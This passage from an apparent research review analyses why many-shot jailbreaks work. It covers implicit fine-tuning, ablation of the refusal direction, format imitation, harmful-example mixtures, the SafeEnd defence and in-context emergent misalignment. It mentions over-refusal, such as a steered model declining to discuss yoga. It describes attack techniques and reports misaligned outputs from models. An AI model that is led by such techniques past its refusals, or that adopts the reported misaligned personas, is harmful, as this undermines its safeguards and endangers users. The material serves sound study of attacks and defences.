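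Finding information in a model's activations wouldn't settle the question either. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out that researchers might read a task from a model's hidden states without knowing which parts of the task the model will carry out. A vector built from examples of compliance might represent "answer the question", "answer harmful questions" or just "write a numbered list". The last possibility matters because Min and colleagues found that examples can help even when their answers are wrong.

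A proper test would use copies of a model such as OLMo saved at each stage of training. Researchers would send every copy the same harmful requests in three forms: alone, after examples of compliance, and with an argument about as long as the examples. They would find the heads whose activity turns a refusal into compliance, separately for the examples and the arguments, then disable each set and measure both effects again. If the explanation is right, disabling the example heads would stop the examples from working but leave the arguments about as effective as before, and disabling the argument heads would do the reverse. If disabling either set stopped both from working, the separation would be an artefact of simple word tasks.

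The comparison across training stages would test the claim about safety training. If safety training fails to counter the examples, the example heads should influence compliance almost as much in the final model as they did after the first stage of fine-tuning, while the argument heads should have less influence than before. The base model is a poor starting point because it rarely refuses anything. The researchers would also need to repeat the measurements on harmless tasks, since a model that had become worse at learning from examples in general would also look safer.

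## Third explanation: examples act like brief retraining

Fine-tuning a model on harmful requests with compliant answers can undo its safety training. A many-shot prompt contains the same kind of data, but the model processes it as input instead of training on it. According to the third explanation, processing the examples changes the model's computation much as a few steps of training on them would, but the change lasts only while the prompt is present. Chen and colleagues call this implicit malicious fine-tuning.

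The training method is gradient descent. It measures the error on a set of examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter that error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

### One layer and one training step

The mathematics is simplest for linear attention, in which a head uses raw similarity scores as weights without first converting them into shares that sum to 1. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer of linear attention can reproduce one step of gradient descent exactly.

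Their setting is linear regression. Each of N examples pairs an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and the model predicts Wx for an input x. One step on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is

ΔW x = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

A linear attention head can compute the same sum. It compares the new input with each earlier one, which gives xᵢ · x, then multiplies each target by its similarity and adds the results. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and η is 0.4. Training gives W = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The attention head gets 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6 without changing any model weights.

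When von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers on such problems, the layers performed as well as one gradient step, and their weights matched the construction. The researchers expected this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### From linear attention to full Transformers

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) applied the linear-attention argument to GPT-style models. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that Transformers used in practice don't have linear attention and that the argument doesn't specify the loss function or training data.

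Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a formula that doesn't need linear attention. Let A(x) be the attention output for a token x alone, and A(C, x) the output when a context C comes before it. The next part of the network multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. Removing the context leaves the result unchanged if W changes by

ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

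Suppose each quantity is a single number, with W = 4, A(x) = 2 and A(C, x) = 3. Then ΔW is 2, and (4 + 2) × 2 equals 4 × 3, since both are 12. The researchers tested a version of the formula for deep networks on a 10-layer Transformer trained on regression, and the two computations agreed to within about a millionth.

The formula works for any prompt, even one without examples, and for a network with random weights, so it can't show that a model is learning anything. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additive updates can be rewritten as gradient steps on some loss. Their better evidence comes from regression tasks, where ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in a similar way and changed the weights in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula but leaves models trained on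 language to future work.

Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every later request, but ΔW depends on the token x, so it changes from one token to the next.

### The refusal direction

If examples work like retraining, they should change whatever makes a model refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. As in activation steering, they computed a difference in activations, subtracting the mean for 128 harmless instructions from the mean for 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer for each formatting token between the instruction and the reply, and kept the vector r that most affected refusals. The direction of r is the refusal direction. When they removed the part of the activations that lay along it, the models answered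 many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, as *Minionese* (2026) notes in its review of this research.

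### The drift under harmful examples

Chen and colleagues plotted the activations at the last token of the prompt on the two axes along which harmful and harmless requests, sent alone, varied most. These axes separated the two groups. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, the activations drifted from the harmful region of the plot to the harmless one. The researchers didn't measure the refusal direction itself.

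The researchers explain the movement with a first-order formula. Let Z(x) be the activation for the new request x, and Lᵢ the loss on the harmful answer in example i. Then

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ,

where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the model's weights. In words, one finds the small weight change that would make each harmful answer more likely, averages these changes over the examples, and works out how far the average would move the activation for the new request.

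The derivation assumes much of what it needs to prove. Chen and colleagues define the activation after reading the examples as the activation after a gradient step, then use ordinary calculus to show that a small step has roughly the effect described above. They base the link between reading and training on the formula from Dherin and colleagues, which holds for any text, not just examples. The approximation also requires small steps, but the activations crossed the whole gap between the harmful and harmless regions.

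The formula doesn't clearly predict the steady drift either, because it divides by N. If all the examples push in about the same direction, the average of sixteen pushes is no larger than a single push. The drift would grow with N only if η also grew, or if the formula used a sum, as the paper's equation for ordinary fine-tuning does.

Research on real fine-tuning gives the account more support. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data, which weakened refusals in 84 of them. They fitted simple classifiers to the original models' activations and applied them unchanged to the new versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. At the last token before the reply, the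 activations for harmful requests had shifted towards those for harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, the classifiers missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this later token, compared with at most 3% at the earlier one.

This resembles the many-shot drift, but some attacks that contain no examples have similar effects. Arditi and colleagues found that adding one optimised string to harmful requests made Qwen 1.8B's activations along the refusal direction look much like those for harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar result for CodeAttack, which presents a request as a programming task. The drift may therefore be a sign that a model is about to comply, whatever the cause.

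The results from Cao and colleagues suggest a more precise test. If a many-shot prompt acts like fine-tuning, the model's representation at the last token of the request should still encode harm, while its representation at the last token before the reply should drift. Chen and colleagues measured only the end of the prompt.

### One refusal after the request

If harmful examples push the activations one way, an example of refusal should push them back. Chen and colleagues tested this with a defence called SafeEnd, which adds the same short exchange after every user request. In that exchange, a user asks how to get past security checks and the assistant refuses.

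The table gives results first without the added refusal, then with it. AdvBench, like HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests, and in both tests harmful examples came before the requests. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests, so their columns show how often a model refused unnecessarily. The last column averages the scores on seven tests of general ability and long-document use.

| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OKTest | Average ability score |
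|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 74.8% → 4.5% | 9.0% → 9.2% | 8.0% → 8.4% | 33.9 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 43.5% → 3.8% | 19.3% → 19.7% | 1.6% → 3.2% | 41.3 → 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.1% → 4.3% | not reported | not reported | 60.1 → 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.2% → 4.0% | not reported | not reported | 61.2 → 60.9 |

The defence worked well on the two small models with few side effects, though Qwen's unnecessary refusals on OKTest doubled from a low base. GPT-4o and Gemini already resisted most of the attacks without it. In a separate test with 32 to 256 harmful examples, attacks succeeded at most 4.2% of the time on any of four models using the defence.

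Chen and colleagues label the table's attack results as coming from 32 examples, but the undefended rates may instead be the highest each model reached. Elsewhere, they report a rate for Qwen of 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% with 256, and they say that Llama reached 63.5% with 64.

The explanation for the defence has a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues write the total shift at the request as the sum of a harmful shift and a safe one:

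ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x).

In the models discussed here, each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. A refusal placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request, so ΔZ_safe(x) is zero there. Any correction must happen later, at the tokens from which the model starts its reply.

A refusal placed before the request could change those activations, but it was much less effective. On HarmBench, the attack on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it among the harmful examples, and 4.2% with it at the end. The 20 refusals that Anil and colleagues placed first also had little effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that one refusal can cancel many harmful examples because it produces an unusually large gradient. If that were the main reason, the refusal should have worked better in the earlier positions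 too.

Recency is a simpler explanation, since the refusal is the last exchange the model reads and the model may just continue in the same way. Recency could also explain why SafeEnd reduced the success of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, to zero on all four models in the table. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a few harmless exchanges after the refusal. The refusal's effect should mostly persist if it works as a counter-update, but fade if it depends on recency.

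### Objections to the equivalence

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the early constructions show what a Transformer could do with the right weights, not what language models do. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's matrices are far less sparse.

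Shen and colleagues' main objection is that the order of examples affects in-context learning but not standard gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Some versions of gradient descent process examples one at a time and are sensitive to order, so they tested those too. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, and the order still affected the model's output more when it read the examples in a prompt than when it was trained on them.

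The researchers also compared the model's ten most likely next tokens after reading the examples with its ten most likely after training on them. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from reading the same examples in two different orders. This is weaker evidence against brief retraining, because they trained the model for 200 passes over at most eight examples, far more than a few small steps.

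Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. One measure compared how reading and fine-tuning changed the output of attention layers. Untrained networks, which can't learn from examples, scored about as high as trained ones. On another measure, of where the heads directed their attention, trained models scored higher than untrained ones on some tasks. Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads, each layer depends only on earlier layers, while the gradient for a layer also depends on later ones. A version of gradient descent without the dependence on later layers matched reading more closely on most measures, but the similarity remained low.

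The resemblance may also weaken as examples accumulate. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 models, both by fine-tuning and through examples in the prompt. The two methods produced similar probabilities for strings when a model had only partly learned a language, but the probabilities diverged as it learned more from additional examples. This is some evidence against the retraining explanation for prompts with hundreds of examples, though the study did not involve refusals.

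*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) describes both this explanation and the Bayesian one as accounts of stylised models. For many-shot jailbreaking, retraining is currently more a useful analogy than an established mechanism.

### Arguments have no target replies

Gradient descent on examples needs a target for each one. In the regression formula, the term W xᵢ − yᵢ is the gap between the model's prediction and the target yᵢ. In a many-shot prompt, the harmful reply in each example serves as the target. An argument contains no such reply. The model could still learn from the argument's text, but this would mainly teach it to write similar arguments. If this narrow version of the account is right, arguments should raise the chance of compliance much less than examples do.

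That prediction fits Claude 2.0, which resisted persuasion but not examples. It fits less well with GPT-4 and the newer models that persuasion affected. Shen and colleagues also point out that, on harmless prompts, telling a model to think step by step can improve its answers without any examples, and that gradient descent may not explain this. Defenders of the account could reply that the formula from Dherin and colleagues covers any text, including arguments, but then the account would no longer predict that examples are stronger than arguments.

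No one seems to have tested the prediction on refusals. The closest evidence is in *HARC*, which includes PAIR, the attack that rewrites a request after each refusal. PAIR's prompts made activations look less harmful while still activating the refusal direction, but those prompts aren't purely arguments. To test the prediction directly, researchers could give a model either examples or an argument of equal length before the same harmful request, then briefly fine-tune separate copies on each text. If the account is right, reading the examples should move the activations in the same direction as training on them, and the argument should move them little whether the model reads it or trains on it.

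## Fourth explanation: the model copies the format of the examples

According to the fourth explanation, examples override safety training because they set a format for the reply that a refusal doesn't fit. For instance, a hundred examples in which an assistant answers every question immediately show that replies in this conversation start with an answer. An argument doesn't set a format, so a refusal remains as natural a continuation as before.

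If only the format of the examples matters, examples of an assistant answering harmless requests should weaken refusals as much as examples of it answering harmful ones.

### Random labels

The idea comes from research on harmless tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They used two methods of extracting an answer from each model. A prompt normally held 16 examples, one of which might pair a film review with the label "positive". The researchers replaced the labels with random ones from the same set, so glowing reviews were often labelled "negative".

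Giving the examples random labels lowered performance by at most about 5 percentage points in nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and examples with random labels still worked much better than no examples.

Other changes lowered the models' scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the researchers gave only inputs or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kinds of input and answer to expect and how to lay them out. The ability to tell a good review from a bad one comes from pretraining.

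The same reasoning could apply to refusals. A model already has the knowledge to answer many harmful requests, so the examples would only have to show it that it should answer instead of refusing. But Min and colleagues didn't test free-text responses, and only hypothesized that their findings extend to them.

These results also fit poorly with the many-shot curve. Performance rose little after about 8 examples, as expected if format is easy to pick up. But Claude 2.0 had barely begun to comply after 8 harmful examples, and its compliance rate was still rising at 205. Format may account for part of the early fall in the loss, but the two-hundredth example probably adds little to a model's knowledge of the format.

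### When the labels matter

Averages over many datasets can hide large effects. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line to the results,

y = β₀ + β₁ · s,

where y is accuracy and s is the percentage of examples with the right label. The slope β₁ was about 0.31. In a task with two labels, random labels are right half the time, so the line implies a loss of about 15 points, several times the average that Min and colleagues reported. Some of the gap comes from the choice of method and score, since the slope was lower with one of the two ways of extracting an answer.

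Results varied widely between datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely incorrect labels. On most of the datasets where labels seemed not to matter, the model did badly even with correct labels. This weakens the original finding, because wrong labels can't reduce a model's accuracy if it learns nothing from the examples.

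Yoo and colleagues also calculated how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples).

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 65% with randomly labeled examples and 70% with correctly labeled ones, correct labels account for 5 of the 20 points gained, a ratio of 0.25. If the model copied only the format, the ratio would be near zero. The ratio rose as the researchers increased the number of examples from 1 to 16, which suggests that the content of examples may matter more in longer prompts.

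Random labels are a mild test because they don't teach a consistent rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label instead, so positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Following these labels would push a model's accuracy below chance, while ignoring them would leave it unchanged. The smaller models stayed near or above chance, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had learned the reversed rule and applied it to new inputs. Format can't explain this, because the reversed examples had the same layout and the same two labels as the correct ones.

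Post-training, as well as size, affects how far a model follows reversed labels. With reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but that of its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. The tuned versions were also better than the originals at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Post-training seems to have made the models better at learning new rules from examples but less likely to abandon ones they already knew.

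Later studies of reversed labels also found that prior knowledge persists. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), up to eight examples with reversed labels lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B but never made it adopt the reversed meanings. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) used the longest prompts each model allowed, and most models still did worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones.

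In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories using a codebook that defines each category. They moved every definition to a different label and added examples that still followed the old scheme. Mistral-7B's average score under the new scheme was at most 0.025 out of 1. When the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, the average rose to between 0.485 and 0.704, depending on the dataset. The texts, their order and the layout stayed the same, so the difference came from which label went with which text.

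### Are unseen answers ruled out?

A weaker version of the format explanation is consistent with these results. Examples might restrict a model to the kinds of answer they show, even if the model also learns which answer goes with which input. A typical many-shot prompt contains no refusals, so this restriction would rule out refusal.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) argues that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers. Six base models with up to 8 billion parameters read eight short descriptions, all labelled "cat", and then had to label a description of a dog. They chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after a balanced set of labels. In another test, where the labels were five nonsense words, four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

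The low probability of "dog" in the nonsense result doesn't show that the examples suppressed that answer. In a related test with four animals, the models gave the right animal a probability of at most 0.2% even when the prompt contained no examples, because a base model can continue a bare description in many different ways.

The four-animal test also better measures how leaving an answer out of the examples affects its probability. When the examples included the label "dog", the average probability of a correct "dog" was 0.33, 0.56 and 0.82 in three models. When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", it fell to 0.04, 0.35 and 0.41. Two of the models still gave substantial probability to an answer that was absent from the prompt. If refusals behave similarly, a prompt without refusals would make them less likely but would not rule them out.

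Liu also separated format from content. When the labels were "very positive" and "very negative", the models almost always began their answers with "very", whichever label was more common. The next word depended on the examples. The probability that "positive" came next was 0.80 to 0.86 after eight examples of "very positive" and 0.05 to 0.17 after eight of "very negative". Some research on models' internal workings suggests a similar split. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that some attention heads attend mostly to the labels in the examples and others mostly to the new input.

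One correct example placed last raised accuracy on the dog descriptions from 0% to 100%, while the same example placed first had no effect. The SafeEnd defence depended similarly on position. But Liu's main tests used base models with no chat format. In one chat model, the gap between one-sided and balanced labels shrank to 18 points when the prompt used the proper chat format.

### Changing the layout and the topic

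Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't depend on the usual chat layout. When Anil and colleagues swapped the labels for user and assistant, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the intercept of the power law moved but its slope hardly changed. The test didn't vary the form of the replies, so it can't show whether that form matters.

The researchers also varied the topic of the examples. When they asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after examples only from the discrimination category, the attack failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as with examples that matched the request. Both sets showed an assistant complying with harmful requests, so showing compliance was not enough for the attack to work. The Bayesian account can explain this, because a run of discriminatory answers is good evidence for a prejudiced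 assistant but weaker evidence for one that will help with anything.

Form may still have played a part in this result. Anil and colleagues print one sample answer for each category. The answer on discrimination is continuous prose, while the other three are numbered steps. If those samples are typical, the narrow set of examples differed from the requests in form as well as in topic. The result for mixed topics was also better than average. When the researchers repeated the test on all four categories, leaving out the matching topic made the attack less effective in most of them, although adding more examples still helped.

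Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed topics in Llama and Qwen models, but most of their prompts also contained an instruction meant to undermine refusals.

### Equal numbers of examples, unequal effects

Dai and Patel's mixtures of harmless and harmful examples also test the format view's main prediction. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers in both kinds of example, which should have kept their style similar. The researchers sent 1,404 harmful requests from three public collections to Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They sent each request twice, with different examples, which gave 2,808 replies for every mixture.

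They compared three hypotheses about the compliance rate P after b harmless and h harmful examples:

- **Total count:** P = f(b + h). The examples teach the model that the assistant complies, and it makes no difference with what.
- **Harmful count:** P = f(h). Harmless examples tell the model nothing new, because it already answers harmless requests.
- **Joint count:** P = f(b, h). Both kinds matter, but not equally. Harmless examples may raise compliance, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

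The total-count hypothesis is the closest to the format view. It predicts that compliance will stay the same if the number of examples is fixed and only the share of harmful ones changes. Dai and Patel tested five shares, from none to all, at each of six totals between 4 and 128. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance varied with the share at every total, and this variation was very unlikely to be due to chance.

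The evidence from GPT-OSS is mixed. When the harmless examples were ordinary conversations, the differences were statistically significant at most totals. When they were close rewrites of the harmful requests (for example, a request for instructions to build a bomb became one about building a computer), no difference was significant at any total. The lack of a difference only weakly supports the format view, because the model hardly responded to examples of either kind.

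To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They fitted

log [P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ · log(h + 1) + β₂ · log(b + 1).

A β₂ of zero means that harmless examples have no effect, a negative value means dilution, and a positive one means amplification. The last column of the table shows what each β₂ implies, assuming natural logarithms, for a model that complies half the time and then receives 63 more harmless examples.

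| Model | β₂ | Result | Compliance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Dilution | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Dilution | 32% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | No significant effect | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slight amplification | 53% |

Adding examples of an assistant complying made Gemma and Llama refuse more often, which is the opposite of what the format view predicts. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, which is close to the Bayesian account. OLMo's results fit the harmful-count hypothesis, but only after preference optimisation.

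The result for GPT-OSS may be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.011, but the test treats every reply as independent even though each request appears many times. Even if the effect is real, the same 63 examples would add only roughly one percentage point to this model's usual compliance rate of about 10%.

### The same examples in a different order

Reordering the examples provides another test, because it changes neither their content nor their form. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples in five orders. Compliance was highest with the harmful examples last, lowest with them first or in the middle, and in between with random and alternating orders. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, while compliance barely changed in GPT-OSS.

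Putting the harmful examples first or in the middle gave nearly the same result, so compliance seems to depend on whether some of them appear close to the final request. In every arrangement, the last example before the request showed an assistant answering a question. If the model were copying only that format, it should have complied equally often each time.

However, the harmful examples' closeness to the request doesn't fully explain their effect. With 48 harmful and 16 harmless examples, Gemma complied with 72.5% of requests when the two kinds alternated and 68.3% when the harmful ones came last.

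### Copying the form while refusing

Dai and Patel also measured format imitation directly. They began every reply in the examples with the same phrase, then checked how often the model's reply began with it. The phrase was the neutral word "Answer" in one version and a cheerful offer to help in the other. Each prompt contained 64 examples, half of them harmful.

Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with the neutral word when the examples opened with it, and 51.5% with the offer to help when the examples opened with that instead. Llama could therefore copy the opening and still refuse in the same reply, which counts against the format explanation's assumption that a refusal doesn't fit the form of the examples.

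Llama copied the neutral opening about nine times in ten, whether a quarter or three quarters of the examples were harmful. But in matching prompts without the opening, making a quarter of the examples harmful lowered its compliance, while making three quarters harmful raised it, so something other than the format must have caused the difference in compliance.

Gemma, by contrast, used the offer to help in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals. That could mean that the format prevents refusal, but Dai and Patel favour the reverse, that a decision to refuse overrides whatever format the model has learned. Gemma's use of the neutral opening supports their reading. Harmful examples raised its compliance by 34 to 42 percentage points, but it adopted that opening in at most 2.9% of all replies, so copying the opening can't have caused an increase that large.

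These tests cover only the first few words of a reply. A model might ignore how the examples open but still copy other parts of their form, such as length, tone and numbered steps. "Form" could also be defined more broadly to include answering the question at all, but the test of the total-count hypothesis already covered that. If it also includes answering harmful questions in particular, this explanation is the same as the idea that the model learns to comply with them.

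### What format imitation can still explain

Format can change how well the examples work, even if it isn't the main thing a model learns from them. Adding the offer of help to every example raised compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo, probably because a reply that begins by offering help is more likely to go on to give it. The effect is limited, since Llama also began many refusals with the same offer.

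The offer to help lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points in Gemma but showed no effect in GPT-OSS. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious or disrupt the way it normally writes when it complies. A defence that looked for stock openings might catch some attacks, but removing those openings could make the remaining examples more effective on a model like Gemma.

Anil and colleagues found that a compliant opening also helped the attack on Claude 2.0 at every prompt length they tried. But they added it after the final request as well as in the examples, so the beginning of the reply was already in the prompt and the model didn't have to copy anything.

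Format imitation therefore seems to help the attack by an amount that depends on the model. To measure this effect, researchers could keep the harmful requests in the examples the same and vary only the form of the answers. One prompt would use only numbered steps, and another would mix steps, prose, dialogue and verse. If the mixed prompt weakened refusals just as much, a shared form would contribute little. They could also include refusals written as numbered steps, with the same opening and length as the compliant answers. A model that copies form should respond to these refusals as it does to the compliant answers, while a model that learns what the assistant is willing to do should refuse more often when the prompt includes them.

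## The same harmful text shown as an example and as a document

Harmful text in a prompt might influence a model simply by being there, or because the model continues it as a pattern. A many-shot prompt can't separate these possibilities, since it contains a lot of harmful text and presents it as the assistant's behaviour. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful text the same and changed only how the prompt presented it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered badly about 30% of the time when the text appeared as examples, and less than 1% of the time when it appeared as documents.

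### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

These experiments measured emergent misalignment, not compliance with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model that picks up a narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts to behave badly elsewhere. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. For example, in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models on unsafe medical advice and found that the models also gave unsafe advice about home repairs. In-context emergent misalignment is the same effect when the bad advice appears only in the prompt.

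One of the test questions came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. When the prompt contained examples of reckless advice on another subject, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. When the same advice appeared as excerpts, Gemini suggested learning a few phrases of the local language. The question is harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse it in either format. The results may not carry over to requests that models are trained to refuse, although in both situations the prompt overrides behaviour the model learned in training.

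### Eight answers, presented in two ways

Each prompt contained eight pieces of bad advice, either all about risky investments or all about extreme sports. In the example version, each piece was an assistant's response to a user's question, and the prompt ended with an empty space for the next response. The document version left out the users' questions and presented the same advice, word for word and in the same order, as excerpts to consult.

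The researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers for each topic. They put 64 questions to Gemini with each set in both versions, which gave 640 replies per version and topic. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counted as misaligned if

alignment < 30 and coherence ≥ 50.

| Topic of the advice | Misaligned after examples | Misaligned after documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
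|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

The examples had the larger effect in all ten sets on both topics, by 11 to 44 points. If the presentation made no difference, either version would be equally likely to have the larger effect in each set, and the chance of the same version having it in all ten would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

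Some of the 64 questions were close to the topics of the advice. When Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, physical risk, health, crime or a vulnerable person, 35 were left, and the gaps were still 27.4 points for finance and 30.0 for sports. However, about 14 of the 35 questions showed no increase in misaligned replies. The coherence rule doesn't explain the gap either, since dropping it made the gap slightly larger.

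Two people also labelled 320 of the replies without knowing which version had produced them, and a third settled their few disagreements. They judged 31.3% of the finance replies and 26.3% of the sports replies misaligned when the harmful text was shown as examples, compared with 0% and 1.3% when it was shown as documents.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can produce similar rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 34.5% for a model trained on financial advice and 27.3% for one trained on sports advice. The match may be a coincidence, because such rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the thresholds (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). The rates also differ for medical advice, which produced 26.8% after fine-tuning but only 4.7% in a smaller test by Liu and colleagues with examples in the prompt.

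### What makes the model carry on

The example version differed from the document version in layout, headings, the users' questions and the empty space at the end. To find out which differences mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice to Gemini in eight ways and collected 128 replies for each.

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, as examples | 37.5% |
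| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's replies, with the same request | 52.3% |

A question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the labels gave the model a reason not to continue it. The label "negative examples" is close to an instruction to do the opposite, so the result for other people's cases is more informative. That result adds to the evidence that a model doesn't simply copy the format of its prompt.

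The request to continue the text had the largest effect. It covered the text's attitude and decision-making as well as its style, so it amounted to asking the model to adopt the behavior shown in the text. With this request, documents that previously had no effect led to more misaligned replies than the examples did.

The request had no such effect when the text was safe. Liu and colleagues wrote sensible advice on the same topics, matched each piece to a harmful one in length to within two words, and tested both on the 35 unrelated questions. They then calculated how much more the request mattered for harmful text:

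(harmful with request − harmful without) − (safe with request − safe without).

This is (54.3 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 54.3 points for finance and (54.3 − 1.4) − (0 − 0) = 52.9 points for sports. The researchers conclude that the effect requires both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

"Harmful content" has to include text that looks harmless but suggests a harmful character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B question-and-answer pairs containing true, innocuous details of Hitler's life (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). After about six pairs, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its average alignment score on 38 other questions also fell, from about 91 to about 74 out of 100. Similar lists about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect, perhaps because they don't suggest any particular character.

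A written description can make a model's replies misaligned without any examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced the advice with a description of a misaligned character, 68.8% of Gemini's replies were misaligned in the finance version and 42.2% in the sports version. With examples, the rates in the same experiment were 41.4% and 23.4%.

On Gemini, a plain instruction could have the same effect as the examples, and often a stronger one, so "showing versus asking" is too simple a description of the contrast. The presentation seems to matter because it indicates whether the text is behaviour to continue or information to consult. Presenting text as behaviour to continue is called continuation framing. A list of examples that ends with an empty space already has this framing, while a document needs something else in the prompt to supply it.

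The result is weaker evidence about arguments, because neither the request nor the description gave the model a reason to behave badly. It also doesn't show whether a model follows the examples or the instruction when they conflict. They conflicted in Camassa and Shiller's experiments, but here both called for the same behavior.

### Could this be ordinary instruction-following?

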